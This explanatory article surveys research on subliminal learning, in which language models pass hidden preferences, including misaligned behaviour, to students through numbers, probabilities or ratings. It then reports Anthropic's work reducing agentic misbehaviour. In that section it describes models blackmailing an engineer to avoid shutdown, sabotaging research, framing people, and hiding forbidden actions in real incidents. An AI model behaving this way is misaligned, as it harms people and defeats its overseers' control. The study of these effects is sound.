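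The original finding held up for Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, and some effects were very large. When the researchers replaced animals with politicians, the control student model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored Trump named him in about 78%.

The transfer of preferences from teacher to student varied by animal, model and type of training data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Gemma, from Google, showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and the European model Ministral showed almost none. Training on chess moves instead of numbers also transferred preferences, but less strongly, perhaps because many of the moves were illegal and added noise.

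The training also affected more than the student's favourite animal. After training on numbers generated by animal-loving teacher models, Qwen gave valid one-word replies to only about half of the questions about animals, compared with 99% before.

### Why copying numbers can copy a taste for owls

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how training on numbers alone can pass on a preference for owls. The typical number it writes is 100w, the strength of its preference is 2w, and w starts at 1. Training a copy to prefer owls more strongly raises w to 1.2, which also raises its typical number from 100 to 120. If a fresh copy of the original model is then trained to write 120, its w must also rise to 1.2, which gives it the same stronger preference for owls.

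A student whose outputs depended on its weights in a different way could learn something else. If its numbers were still 100w but its liking for owls were 3 − w, copying the teacher's numbers would make it like owls less. If its numbers and its liking for owls depended on separate weights, copying the numbers would not change how much it liked owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) describe how much each output for input x responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

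s = η · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] · d

where η is a small positive step size and E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η · E[‖J(x)d‖²] ≥ 0

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change, d, came from one small training step that increased its preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't reduce the student's preference for owls.

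The result applies to small steps and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, so it is consistent with the failures for elephants and tigers after thousands of steps. It also depends on the shared starting point, because if the starting weights differ, the average of squares becomes an average of products, which can be positive or negative.

### Whether the two models must match

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for Qwen and OLMo, an open American model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. Across three animals, with each model serving as teacher in turn, the largest rise was 1.3 percentage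 points.

Later, much larger experiments did find transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their starting weights or the order in which they read their training text. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia, a family of small open models.

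| How teacher and student differ | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues show that chance would produce far fewer such students in every row. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that a shared start is enough under certain conditions. A shared start still makes a large difference when the student sees only numbers. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow very long training, which made the students worse at ordinary language.

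The team also tested a method that developers increasingly use, in which the student generates ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and transfer was not consistently stronger between matching models. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text. In one version of the method, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

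Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference is separate from its ability to pick one up, and that the two develop at different times during training. A model could therefore pass its traits to other models even if copies of itself don't pick them up.

### What carries the trait, and how fragile it is

No single number seems to stand for a panda. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet Tang and colleagues reproduced much of the effect using only how often the biased teacher used each number. They replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that matched those frequencies. These artificial sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Slight shifts in how often thousands of numbers appear may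 be enough in some models, while others may depend more on their order.

According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), another line of work attributes the effect to the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. The paper also describes research in which misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student, so the effect isn't limited to favourite animals. Traits may also change slightly when they pass to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on the output of a teacher that loves one thing, such as the colour emerald, often also comes to favour similar things.

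Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the whole effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to train a large model by freezing its weights and training a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's capacity depends on a setting called rank. In their tests on Qwen, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the general claim because they obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

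Nief and colleagues' findings about context are more relevant to values. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using the standard opening instruction that tells the student it is Qwen. With the same instruction at test time, the student named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the instruction told it that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 19.9%, about the same as for a student trained with a blank instruction. Switching off the trained adjustment at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals they tested.

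A model's preference for wolves hardly counts as an inherited value if it weakens when one line of the prompt changes, though it could still matter in a product that always uses the same prompt.

### Whether ratings can carry hidden traits

A model that rates answers may also pass on a trait without writing anything. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own outputs, each given a single score by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student sometimes picked up the preference, but only under certain conditions. The researchers detected no transfer from judges that had acquired the same preference from other data or had started as a different model.

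Human raters have traits too, and researchers ran a small experiment to see whether those traits appear in a trained model. They took ratings from people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations about neutral tasks. They trained four copies of a small Qwen model, each on about 600 pairs of replies from one country, then asked each copy survey questions that people in all four countries had also answered.

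No copy of the model reliably matched opinion in its own raters' country better than opinion in the other countries. The American and British copies matched their own countries slightly better and the Chilean and Mexican copies slightly worse, but all four differences were within the margin of error. All four copies were closest to American and British opinion, probably because of what the model had learned before it was trained on the ratings.

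The researchers did find small differences in style. The copy trained on American ratings used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. Of the 22 features compared, only these three clearly differed, and about one would be expected to differ by chance. A program used to tell the two copies' writing apart was right 53% of the time. Because there was only one copy per country, the differences could come from the randomness of training rather than the raters.

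This is weak evidence in both directions. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 600 pairs may be too few to convey an opinion. The experiment also can't detect a taste that raters in all four countries share, since every copy would have learned it.

### Choosing the values on purpose

Developers can also write example answers to teach values they have chosen. Anthropic tried this after finding in 2025 that its own and other companies' models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated the cause and changed its training.

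Anthropic's researchers considered whether the ratings and example answers had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety data. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. If they are right, the model inherited its tendency to blackmail from that text.

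Two results support this explanation. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as though its safety training were tied to the name. Misbehaviour also fell after the team trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. Neither result shows that science fiction in particular caused the misbehaviour, because the stories could have helped whatever the cause.

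The team then compared ways of teaching Sonnet 4 to behave better. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to do harm | 30 million | 15% |
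| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines and reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the example sets in the second and third rows, the AI always declines, but in the third it is more likely to explain what would be wrong with the alternative. A refusal without an explanation fits many possible goals. The AI might have declined out of honesty, because it had another task to finish, or because it never considered the harmful option. An explanation rules out some of these possibilities, and a model that copies the whole reply copies the explanation too.

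Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected examples with a preference model, which the company had trained to predict ratings, than when they had another model simply check that the AI had declined. They think the preference model was poor at judging behaviour in situations so unlike ordinary chat.

The result from the advice data is the most striking, because in that data the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on it worked with a twenty-eighth of the data and also gave the best overall result in a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

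Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. In one experiment, training on these documents and on stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a test on a smaller model, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had learned some of the material as facts about a character without fully adopting it.

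### The model that writes the lessons

Claude wrote most of this material. For the advice data, it invented dilemmas, drafted replies, then rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. The constitution didn't determine everything in the result, which also depended on which model wrote the data. The team used Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

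Sonnet 4 was writing lessons for another copy of itself, or for the model it was trained from. Hidden traits pass most easily in a setup close to this one. The lessons might also pass on any unnoticed preference Sonnet 4 had, and reading them might not reveal it. Having an unrelated model write the lessons would reduce this risk, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some would remain. An easier check would be to have two different models write the same lessons, train a student on each set, and look for differences that the constitution doesn't explain.

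Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models from earlier generations, and they caution that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

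The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most direct training barely carried over, and they measured their successes on a few kinds of dilemma. By December, Anthropic was judging newer models by a much wider range of behaviour, including what they did in real incidents. Example answers can evidently teach a chosen value well enough to change what a model does in some situations that the examples never mention. It is still hard to predict which situations those will be, and in the others the model's behaviour may come from its older data.
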